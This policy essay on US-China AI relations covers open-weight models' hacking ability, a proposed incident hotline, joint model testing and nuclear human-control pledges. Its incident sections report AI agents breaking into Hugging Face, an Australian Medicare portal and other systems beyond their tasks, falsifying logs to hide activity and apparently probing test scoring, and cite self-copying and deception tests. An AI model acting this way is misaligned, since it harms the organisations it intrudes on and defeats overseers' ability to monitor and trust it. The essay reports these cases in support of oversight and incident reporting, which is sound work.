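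The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, puts GLM-5.3 about level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own tests suggest a smaller gap. On ExploitBench, a test built from flaws in Chrome, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells a competing closed model and has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the danger. But Z.ai itself reported that its score on the same test, which also credits partial progress, rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in one generation. Epoch's broader measure is probably the better guide to overall hacking ability, though an attacker may need only the one skill at which a model excels.

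Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests underestimated the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting Epoch's May estimate by that factor would give a gap of nearly eight months. However, people who run private tests often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly hosted model can look less capable than it is.

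### What a few months are worth

If criminals can download an equivalent model within months, keeping the strongest closed models away from them only delays the danger. AISI calls this delay "preparation time" for defenders. A bank that needs three months to repair its software can finish within any of AISI's estimates, but a hospital that needs six months would finish two months late if the delay were four months and one month early if it were seven.

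Some defenders also get access to capable models later than others. Chinese banks benefit when organisations with early access to Mythos fix widely used software, but the banks cannot use the model to inspect their own systems. If their first comparable tool is an open-weight model, they may get it on the same day as criminals.

Low prices can offset part of the lag. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Claude. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 76%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may fail at the same step every time and a defender may notice the first few. Even so, a weaker model could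 be dangerous before it catches up.

### What each country wants from open models

China has commercial and political reasons to publish weights. Its cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The committee's report also cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with lasting ties to Chinese products. State investment funds and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses.

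The strategy suits developing countries. A ministry with a small budget can run a downloaded model on its own servers, adapt it to a local language and keep its citizens' data in the country. The strategy also suits Chinese companies that cannot buy enough advanced chips, because foreign users run the models on their own computers. Chinese businesses that build on domestic open models do not have to worry that an American company will cut off their access.

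The US government also supports open models but wants American ones to lead. *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft* (Güldoğan, 2026) reports that in July Bessent wrote that the administration backed open-source AI but that open source was "not open season on American IP". He was objecting to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. In September he told Congress that large American laboratories must not be allowed to shape the rules to keep out competitors, as Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reported. He also called for more American open models to compete with China, according to *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026).

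American companies often choose Chinese models because they are cheap, good and easy to adapt. The House committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the programming tool Cursor about this, and concluded that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance. Their report compares this to Huawei's sale of cheap network equipment to rural American carriers. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. Replacing a model could be harder, because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

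### Bessent's charge about cyberattacks

On 20 November, the day the House committees published their report, Bessent told CNBC that the models that had spread around the world were mostly Chinese and that any AI-based attack seen today came from them. Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos* also quotes him as calling the models dangerous. He said the best defence was to keep American laboratories in the lead. AsiaOne's report of the interview includes neither evidence for the charge nor a Chinese response. Bessent had made a similar claim about the French refrigerators eight days earlier, and the Chinese professor quoted in Global Times replied that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence.

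The charge is false if taken literally. Criminals used Claude to extort money from hospitals in 2025, and Anthropic has accused the Chinese state of using Claude for spying. ynet reports that in October 2024 OpenAI blocked accounts linked to Iranian hackers who had used ChatGPT to study industrial equipment and develop code for attacks.

There is better evidence for the narrower claim that attackers sometimes use Chinese models. Ukraine's investigators found malicious software that sent requests to Alibaba's Qwen. The House committees also cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool, powered by a DeepSeek model, to break into several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. These cases do not show whether the attackers would have failed without a Chinese model.

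The share of attacks that involve Chinese models would be hard to establish. Anthropic and OpenAI can examine their customers' accounts and publish what they find, but people who run downloaded weights leave no such record, so public evidence probably understates the use of open models. Chinese models are also widely used, making up 41% of the models that people download from Hugging Face, according to The Wire China, so many attackers would use them even if they were no more dangerous than the alternatives.

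### Signs of a change in China

In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part in the meetings, which also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The authorities wanted to protect China's national security and technological position, and concern about American models such as Mythos had made the discussions more urgent.

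The authorities had not yet decided anything, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August despite the discussions. Four months later, the House report still described the restrictions only as something Beijing had reportedly considered.

Companies have made smaller changes. Z.ai's two-week delay, which it justified on safety grounds, is the clearest precedent for a joint rule. The company also released GLM-5.3 under a licence more restrictive than the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a product. The House committees found that some new Chinese licences required large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Those terms may bring in money, but criminals will ignore them.

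Some Chinese developers already withhold the weights of strong models. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's service. Publishing the weights of every model is therefore not a fixed principle of Chinese AI policy. A company that wants to charge for its best model might welcome a safety rule that gave it another reason to withhold the weights.

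### The case for starting with open models

Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, argued in The Wire China in June that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for US-China agreement. Researchers anywhere can download the models and test whether they meet a standard, without trusting the developer or visiting its data centre. Both governments want open models to flourish, and both would suffer if a serious accident turned the public against these models. Loke and Casper suggest starting with a technical working group that could later develop shared standards for high-risk models, and perhaps agree on capabilities that no developer should release.

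Both countries have begun evaluating open models. China's internet regulator urged open-model developers in 2025 to assess security flaws more carefully, and a government-affiliated institute tested 15 Chinese open models for programming. CAISI, the American testing office, has examined models from DeepSeek and others.

Their argument about checking compliance is strong. If the two countries agreed not to publish models above a certain level of hacking ability, each could download the other's releases and test them. Each could then detect a violation almost at once, which is rarely possible with promises about AI. But a country could only punish its rival for the release, not get the weights back, so an agreement would also need testing before publication, when only the developer has the model. Testing is also less reliable for hidden behaviour. The House committees warn that Chinese models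 can differ from American ones in ways that ordinary tests may miss.

The claim about shared interests is weaker. Both countries value open models, but a ban on publishing the strongest ones would hurt China more, because leading American companies already keep theirs closed. In the earlier safeguards game, each country gained 5 if both complied. Suppose that complying with the ban reduces the United States' payoff by 1 and China's by 4. The United States would comply if it saw more than a 20% chance that China would too, while China would need to see more than an 80% chance that the United States would. Even if China fully trusted the United States, it would refuse if it saw more than a 20% chance that attackers could get an equivalent model from a third source.

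Loke and Casper also warned that either side might be tempted to use safety standards against the other. Events since June partly support this warning. The House committees cite American government tests of Chinese models in a report whose first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. A Chinese official who reads it could reasonably conclude that agreeing to safety tests would help Washington take customers away from Chinese companies.

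### What a joint rule could require

Testing before release is the mildest option. Each country would require its own developers to submit a model to an approved tester before publishing the weights. The tester should first remove the safeguards, since attackers will, and then measure what the model can do. It should also leave a margin for later improvements. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models it tested because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

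Neither country has such a requirement for every strong open model. Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary pre-release evaluations of high-risk frontier models, but The Next Web reports that the resulting framework has so far not covered open-source ones. Each government could close this gap on its own, without giving the other unpublished weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test of Kimi K3 by CAISI and AISI, but those institutes belong to two allies, the United States and Britain.

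Under delayed or staged release, defenders would use a model on the developer's servers before anyone could download it. Z.ai did this for two weeks with GLM-5.3. The hospital in the earlier example, which was two months late, would need a two-month delay. A fixed delay would be simple to check, but a delay that lasted until software makers had repaired the flaws the model found would protect more people. Developers would object to an open-ended wait, particularly if a slow software maker could hold up their product. A delay also offers less protection against flaws that the model finds after its release.

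A capability threshold would go further by keeping the weights of any model above a certain level closed. The governments would have to set that level using tests of dangerous abilities, rather than the amount of computing used in training. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, roughly one-seventeenth of the amount at which Biden's order required American developers to report.

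It may already be late to set a threshold for hacking. A rule against publishing any model that could take over The Last Ones would already have applied to Kimi K3. The governments could choose a harder test and raise the threshold again as defences improved. They might have more time to set one for help with biological weapons, where there is less public evidence that models provide meaningful help. But AISI's lag estimates cover only cyber capabilities, so they cannot show how much time remains.

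Shared defensive work would be easier because it would not restrict anyone's product. The US Treasury's Project Gold Eagle collects lessons about protecting banks from AI-assisted attacks and shares them among federal agencies. Z.ai's Open Source Shield offers security checks and model access to selected open-source projects, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Many American and Chinese companies depend on the same open-source software, so the two programmes could agree on which projects to check first and publish the repairs. Each could disclose unrepaired flaws only to the software's maintainers, to avoid giving the other government a means of attack.

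### Objections to keeping weights closed

Open weights have uses that a hosted service cannot fully replace. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to a developer, and a business can rely on a model that nobody will change or withdraw. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own. A threshold would leave today's ordinary open models available, but users would lose more of these benefits as useful new models crossed it.

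Restricting open-weight models would also concentrate power. Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteer programmers should have advanced defensive tools, instead of depending on a few companies to decide who deserves access. Bessent's warning about large laboratories rests on a similar concern. Developing countries might resent an agreement in which the United States and China kept the best models under their own companies' control, and China would then lose some of the goodwill its open models have earned.

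Clem Delangue, whose company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its own break-in, thinks open models can help defenders prevent far more attacks than they cause. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right, depending on the target. When a model becomes public, a technology company with its own engineers gains a useful tool, while a clinic running old software mostly faces new attackers. Delaying the release would help the clinic only if someone used the time to update its systems.

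Enforcement would be manageable at first, because few companies can train a model near the frontier and both governments know who they are. It would become harder as training costs fell and developers elsewhere caught up. Chinese models spread worldwide through Hugging Face, even though China blocks the site. A company in a third country could publish there without either government's permission. The two governments could ask large platforms to remove a model that exceeded the threshold, but people who already had copies could still share them directly.

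## Warning of AI incidents and sharing ways to test models

Rules against misuse assume that somebody is trying to do harm, but in 2026 AI agents also broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Some of the companies running them were slow to notice or to tell anyone. If an agent in one country breaks into a system in the other without being told to, officials there will see an intrusion from their main rival and have to guess the reason. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could help them find out, but only if the other government knows what happened.

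### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in July when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

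Another OpenAI agent, working on a research task, got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Newspapers had reported the incident by 23 September. This time the victim was a foreign government, though one allied with the United States.

Other disclosures took months. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, and Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents dated back to April. OpenAI agents took over a German wiki in the spring, but Reuters revealed this only in September. *AI Almost Started World War III with China* (Torres, 2026), published in a newsletter that advocates shutting down the AI companies, lists these and other cases.

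Some writers think the alarm is overdone. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition, but accepts that such software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. An alert system can work without settling the question of volition, because a network's owner needs to know which machines the agent reached and whether it is still running.

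Bessent said that the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this helped Beijing see how powerful the technology was (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). If he is right, an American company learned of a Chinese leak that Beijing would have wanted to hear about quickly.

### How an alert would travel

A workable warning system would take reports from victims as well as developers. A developer can monitor its own agents, but in the July incident the victim noticed first. When someone runs an open-weight model on a rented server, only the victim or the cloud company can report an incident.

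The company then has to tell its government. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Each country has part of such a system.

In the United States, reporting duties come mainly from state laws. A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, which would exclude most of this year's cases. A separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. A 2022 federal law also provides for reports within 72 hours, but only from operators of critical infrastructure that have been attacked, so it doesn't cover developers whose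 agents cause an attack.

Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, argues that the main weakness of any warning channel is that governments may not know about an AI incident. Governments own nuclear weapons and know what they have done with them, but frontier AI belongs to companies. Some of this year's break-ins came to light only because the companies reported themselves.

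China's reporting rules set shorter deadlines. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators have had four hours. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. But those regulations deal largely with illegal content, and the cybersecurity rules deal mainly with damage to networks inside China, so it is much less clear that a Chinese company would have to tell Beijing if its AI agent broke into an American hospital's network.

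The government then has to decide whether to warn the other country. The three main suggestions for a threshold would give different results:

- Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
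- The American proposal covers incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, the break-in would have met Triolo's test and probably failed Chan's. Whether it met the American test would depend on who was judging.

A very low threshold for alerts would overwhelm the people answering the line. Torres quotes an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. If there were 20,000 in three months, that would be more than 200 a day, nearly all of no interest to Beijing. If one in a thousand crossed the threshold, there would be an alert every four or five days, which a small office could manage.

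A threshold based on harm would be hard to apply on the first day, when nobody knows the full harm. The governments might do better to list critical systems, such as hospitals, banks and power grids, and send an alert whenever an agent gets into one of them. They would also have to decide whether to report their own mistakes. According to a CNN account cited in *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline* (Kahn, 2026), the US military launched aircraft earlier this year to intercept a Chinese ship because an AI-generated intelligence report wrongly suggested that it was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. A channel limited to companies' products would not have covered this case.

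Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The type of incident affects who should respond, because the most useful person after an accident is an engineer who can stop the agent, while a criminal attack requires police to preserve evidence and look for suspects. Sisson also thinks that news of an incident involving nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach both leaders.

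Triolo would give the routine work to dedicated technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. CAISI, the American testing office, is an obvious candidate. Trump might prefer the Super Intelligence Force he set up this autumn, but he put his director of national intelligence in charge of it, and Beijing would hesitate to tell an intelligence chief about a weakness in its hospitals. China's internet regulator and its national computer emergency response centre both have relevant experience.

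The message could be short. It should give the developer's name, the network addresses the agent used, when the agent was active, whether it is still running, and a phone number for someone who can answer questions. It need not explain how the model works or which software flaw the agent exploited. A useful reply would confirm receipt and report any traces of the agent the other side had found.

| Step | United States | China |
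|---|---|---|
| Company or victim detects the incident | Mostly the companies' own monitoring | Mostly the companies' own monitoring |
| Report to own government | State laws in California and, from January 2027, New York | One to four hours for serious cybersecurity incidents; separate duties in AI rules |
| Decision to warn the other country | Political promise, no published threshold | Political promise, no published threshold |
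| Office that sends and receives | Not announced | Not announced |
| Reply | No agreed duty or deadline | No agreed duty or deadline |

### Where the channel stood in December 2026

Bessent put the American proposal to He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier, in Manhattan on 20 September. According to Stanciuc, Bessent described it as a way to communicate, nothing like a treaty, and the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks. Four days later, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm the hotline. The spokesman declined and suggested asking the responsible department, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线* (2026). Both governments then included the channel in their summit texts.

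On 3 October, a week after those texts, Brown reported that Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. The presidents had apparently agreed that there should be a channel and left the details of how it would work for later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

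The Shenzhen summit added little. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese readout described in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but announced no major breakthrough. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November and would be prepared through the trade talks that Bessent and He lead. It counted their September meeting as the first round, which would explain why the summit texts referred to a "next" exchange. No other outlet seems to have reported the date, and it is unclear whether the session went ahead.

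On 3 December Qiu Wenxing, a senior diplomat at the Chinese embassy in Washington, said he wanted 2027 to be a "year of implementation" for US-China relations, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触* (2026). The incident channel still needs to be implemented. As of early December, the two governments had promised to create one but had given no public sign that it was working.

### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

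Suppose an American company asks an AI agent to collect medical statistics, and the agent gets into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, copies files and crashes the system that schedules operations. Under China's reporting rules, officials could know within hours of hospital staff noticing, but the American developer might not know for a week.

Investigators in Beijing would find traffic from an American cloud company, very fast automated activity and altered logs. This evidence would fit an attack by American intelligence or an accident equally well, since the OpenAI agents at Hugging Face falsified logs with no government behind them. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was "unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other" in such a case, The Straits Times reported.

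Some evidence would help distinguish a spy from a stray agent. A spy would probably want particular patients' records or a hidden way to return, while a stray agent would be more likely to take files connected with its task. An accident might also hit unrelated organisations in other countries, including American ones. But an agent's motives can be odd. The research organisation METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, which nobody at Hugging Face could have guessed from the intrusion alone.

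The best evidence would come from the developer. If it says that it stopped the agent at 09:40, Beijing can check whether the hospital's own records show the activity ending then. The developer should take its records from machines the agent could not reach, because an agent that falsifies one set of logs may falsify others.

A claim that an incident was an accident is more credible when it includes details the other side can check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Beijing at first thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. It expects Washington to say "this was an accident" within a day after 90% of real accidents, and after 60% of attacks as a cover story. That claim alone raises Beijing's estimate of the probability of an accident only from 50% to 60%. If Washington adds details that the hospital can confirm, which it could do after 80% of accidents but only 10% of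 attacks, the estimate rises to about 89%.

Silence is harder to interpret. On the same assumptions, Washington stays silent after 10% of accidents and 40% of attacks, so a day without a message lowers the probability of an accident to 20%. But if American companies are so slow to notice accidents that Washington stays silent after 80% of them, the same silent day should raise the probability to about 67%. Beijing could therefore draw the wrong conclusion by overestimating how much the US government knows about American companies. Washington could reduce that danger by sending an early message that it has no information yet and is asking the developers.

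A false report could do more damage than a late one. If Washington called a spying operation an accident and Beijing found out, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe the next message, even a true one. An honest mistake could also do harm. If a developer announced that it had stopped an agent while a copy was still running, a hospital could reconnect its machines too early.

A warning alone would also not stop the agent. Kahn describes an AI system that hacks banks and copies itself to servers around the world, so that nobody can shut it down without shutting down large parts of the internet. A warning would give banks in the other country some time to protect themselves, but the two governments would then need cloud companies in many countries to find and remove the copies. Neither government has proposed a procedure for that.

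### Lessons from earlier hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an important message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington and be translated. In June 1963, the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct line, which opened that August. It used two teleprinter links instead of a telephone because written messages are less likely to be mistranslated, and operators tested it every hour.

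The Washington-Moscow hotline had its first major use in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israel attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. Soviet officers who saw them on radar might otherwise have thought the aircraft were joining the war. An AI alert would have the same purpose, but Johnson knew where his aircraft were going, while a president might first learn from Beijing that an American AI agent had entered a Chinese hospital's computer systems.

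Al-Sayed examines a closer model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which grew out of a 1987 US-Soviet agreement. The two centres operate around the clock and exchange standard notifications that arms control agreements require. She thinks a fixed format could make governments work out technical and procedural questions in advance. The centres also had routine messages to send, so their staff knew the system before any emergency. The need for regular contact is the theme of *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an essay on the AI line.

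In 2013, the United States and Russia began using the centres for cyber incidents as well. Three years later, the Obama administration used that link to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. A line meant to prevent misunderstandings can easily become another place to make accusations, and that could happen to the AI channel too.

China's record on crisis communication is less encouraging than the Soviet Union's. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which Washington called a mistake, Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for a week. When an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. The two militaries agreed to set up a telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that a hotline to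 China had rung for hours in an empty room the couple of times Americans tried it. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Specialists offer several explanations for why China may not answer a call in a crisis. Chinese officers rarely speak to foreigners before the leadership has agreed on a position, and in a crisis that takes time. Refusing a call is a way to show anger. Many Chinese strategists also believe that reliable crisis lines would make American forces feel safer operating close to China, and Beijing would rather they stayed away.

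The last reason applies less to AI. Beijing gains nothing if an American AI agent remains in a hospital, and it has notified Washington when that suited it, as before its September 2024 test of a long-range missile over the Pacific. Bessent and He also have a working relationship that has survived several trade disputes. But the first official who picks up needs to answer an alert at any hour, and the old habit of waiting for instructions could prevent that. Regular test messages would reveal the problem before an emergency.

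### Exchanging ways to test models

Bessent also expects the two countries to share ways to test advanced models before release. A developer or government tester decides which dangers to look for, such as hacking or help with a biological weapon. The tester then gives the model tasks, measures how well it does with and without safeguards, and compares the results with a threshold at which the company should delay or cancel the release.

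The most useful subject for the two countries to discuss may be how to stop a test from causing an incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during tests. American and Chinese testers could compare how they cut test machines off from the internet, watch for unexpected traffic, and stop all the agents at once. A Chinese tester who learned to do this better would protect American networks and get almost no help in building a stronger model.

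The legal scholar Gilad Abiri would go further, arguing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. Chinese companies already have to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the public many generative AI services, but the assessment gives great weight to political and other illegal content. American reviews deal more with dangerous capabilities but are voluntary. According to Brown, though, Bessent said on *The Axios Show* that the administration reserved the right to intervene if a company pressed ahead despite safety concerns.

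The two countries also have different kinds of testing bodies. RAND noted in January 2025 that China had no official national counterpart to the US AI Safety Institute. A month later, Chinese institutions launched an association to represent the country abroad, but testing remains spread among several organisations.

| Body | Position | Testing work | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Part of the US Commerce Department | Tests American models by agreement, and Chinese models it can download | Depends on companies' consent for unreleased models |
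| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Research institute under the industry ministry | Runs safety benchmarks with Chinese companies | Its ministry also promotes the industry |
| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Tests for hacking, biological risks, deception and self-copying | Also develops its own models |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of Chinese institutions | Speaks for its members in exchanges with foreign institutes | Has no power over companies |

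CAISI therefore has no single Chinese partner. An exchange would probably need both the Shanghai laboratory, which does the most similar technical work, and the academy, which is closer to the ministry that could turn a good practice into a standard.

### Loss of control as a shared concern

Testers can compare methods only for dangers that both sides take seriously. Chinese scientific evidence on loss of control is fairly strong. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, had copied themselves to run as separate systems in 50% and 90% of trials respectively, with only ten trials for each model. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given them suitable tools, so the experiment showed that the models were able to do it but not that they tend to.

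The Shanghai laboratory published a wider set of tests in July 2025, sorting the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the red zone, but some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for self-copying and deception. Developers have since released far more capable models, so the finding that none reached the red zone is out of date.

Scientists from both countries have also made joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants have included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio from Canada, Stuart Russell from the United States and Andrew Yao from China. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about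 its ability to do any of these things. The Hugging Face attack came close to crossing the red lines on cyberattacks and deception.

In Venice that September, the group asked governments to prepare for emergencies together by having their national safety authorities agree on incident reporting and contingency plans. In Shanghai in July 2025, it called for developers to show that their systems were safe before deployment. The scientists proposed versions of both the incident channel and the testing exchange before the two governments did. Their agreement is weak evidence of wider opinion because they attended out of existing concern. However, several of the Chinese participants advise their government.

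Xi used similar language in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that the technology always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But two months earlier, his foreign ministry had warned against "fear-mongering" when American companies called for slower development, according to Curi and Caputo's *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (2026).

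American officials' statements are just as divided. Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in Shenzhen and added that "we have to watch it", VOA reported. When Brown's colleague at Axios asked about executives who feared losing control of their models, Bessent answered that they should slow down. Neither government proposes to make companies slow down. Both are willing to say that people must stay in control of AI, but they treat a general slowdown as someone else's idea, so talks on preventing and reporting accidents have a better chance than talks on the pace of development.

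### Locks on a rival's weapons

The usual precedent for making a rival safer is Permissive Action Links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons that the United States helped the Soviet Union understand in the 1960s. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without permission could have destroyed an American city, so better Soviet locks protected Americans. By the same reasoning, the United States and China should each want the other's developers to keep their AI agents under control.

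RAND attributes the success of cooperation with the Soviet Union partly to earlier contact between US and Soviet experts. Similar cooperation with China and Pakistan later ran into trouble for lack of such contact, even though circumstances were otherwise favourable. On this view, ordinary meetings between testers have some value now even if they produce no results, because the participants will know each other when a more urgent need arises.

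The comparison is weaker on the technology. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, but several AI safety methods also make models more useful:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the better-rated ones, can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. It can equally teach a model to follow a government's ideology.
- A test of hacking ability is a set of tasks with a way to score them. A developer can use the same tasks and scores to train a model to hack.
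- Research on the inner workings of models aims to show whether they are safe, but in a few cases it has inspired more efficient designs. These are especially valuable to Chinese companies with limited access to advanced chips.

Even a pure safety improvement could encourage risky behaviour. According to RAND, American officials decided against giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons because they feared it would then keep the weapons at higher readiness. Safer AI might likewise persuade the Chinese military to use it in more places. China's vice-premier Ding Xuexiang made a similar connection at Davos in January 2025, when he said that a driver needs working brakes before pressing the accelerator with confidence. He was arguing for safety, but an American official worried about losing the AI race could take his remark as a reason not to share safety improvements with China.

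Chinese researchers will probably discover most of these methods anyway, so withholding them may only gain time. RAND accepts this but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. RAND's argument has weakened since, because by this autumn open Chinese models were a few months behind the best American ones, and an agent built on one of them could do a lot of damage if it escaped human control.

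RAND suggests starting with procedures. The two countries could compare their risk management frameworks, the capability levels at which developers should take more care, and their experience running safety institutes, without handing over any test or training method. The United States might learn more about incident reporting than it teaches, because China has made companies report incidents for years and the United States is only beginning to. In a first session, each side could explain who in its own system would have heard about the Hugging Face attack, and when.

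## Human control of nuclear and military decisions

Armed forces set their own rules for using AI, and American and Chinese leaders have made two promises about those rules. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi said in a short written statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that a human should take part in any major military action. The second promise would cover far more than the first, but the evidence for it is mainly what Bessent told a television interviewer.

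### The Lima sentence

Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The readout mentions human control only for nuclear weapons, and says the two countries should develop other military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

The sentence in which Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons does not mention AI, although the surrounding passage is about AI. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) interpreted it in the obvious way, as ruling out control by AI. Read literally, the promise would also rule out a simple automatic trigger with no AI in it, so the two governments did not have to agree on what counts as AI.

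In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said the United States and China had never made this statement before. WUTC (2024) reported that he saw it as a first step in dealing with a long-term strategic risk. No legislature approved this political promise, no court can enforce it, and a later president could drop it without breaking a law.

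The agreement took more than a year to negotiate but required almost no change to either country's forces. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy had already promised to keep a human "in the loop", and Britain and France had made similar commitments. China's top leaders control their nuclear weapons tightly and say they would never use them first. For most of its nuclear history, China has also kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. An automatic launch system would take power away from either country's president, so both presidents had a personal reason to agree.

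The American review covered all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decision, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. Software could therefore interpret satellite data, estimate the size of an attack and recommend a response without breaking the Lima promise. This gap will matter more if China comes to rely on launching its missiles before incoming ones land, because its leaders would have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. The Pentagon believes China is building the ability to launch that quickly.

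### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

On 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described the new understanding to CNBC in three ways that differ in meaning. AsiaOne reported all three, using the administration's abbreviation "SI" for AI.

| Bessent's words | What they would cover |
|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision by software, however small |
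| SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Large actions, from start to finish |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The start of a large operation |

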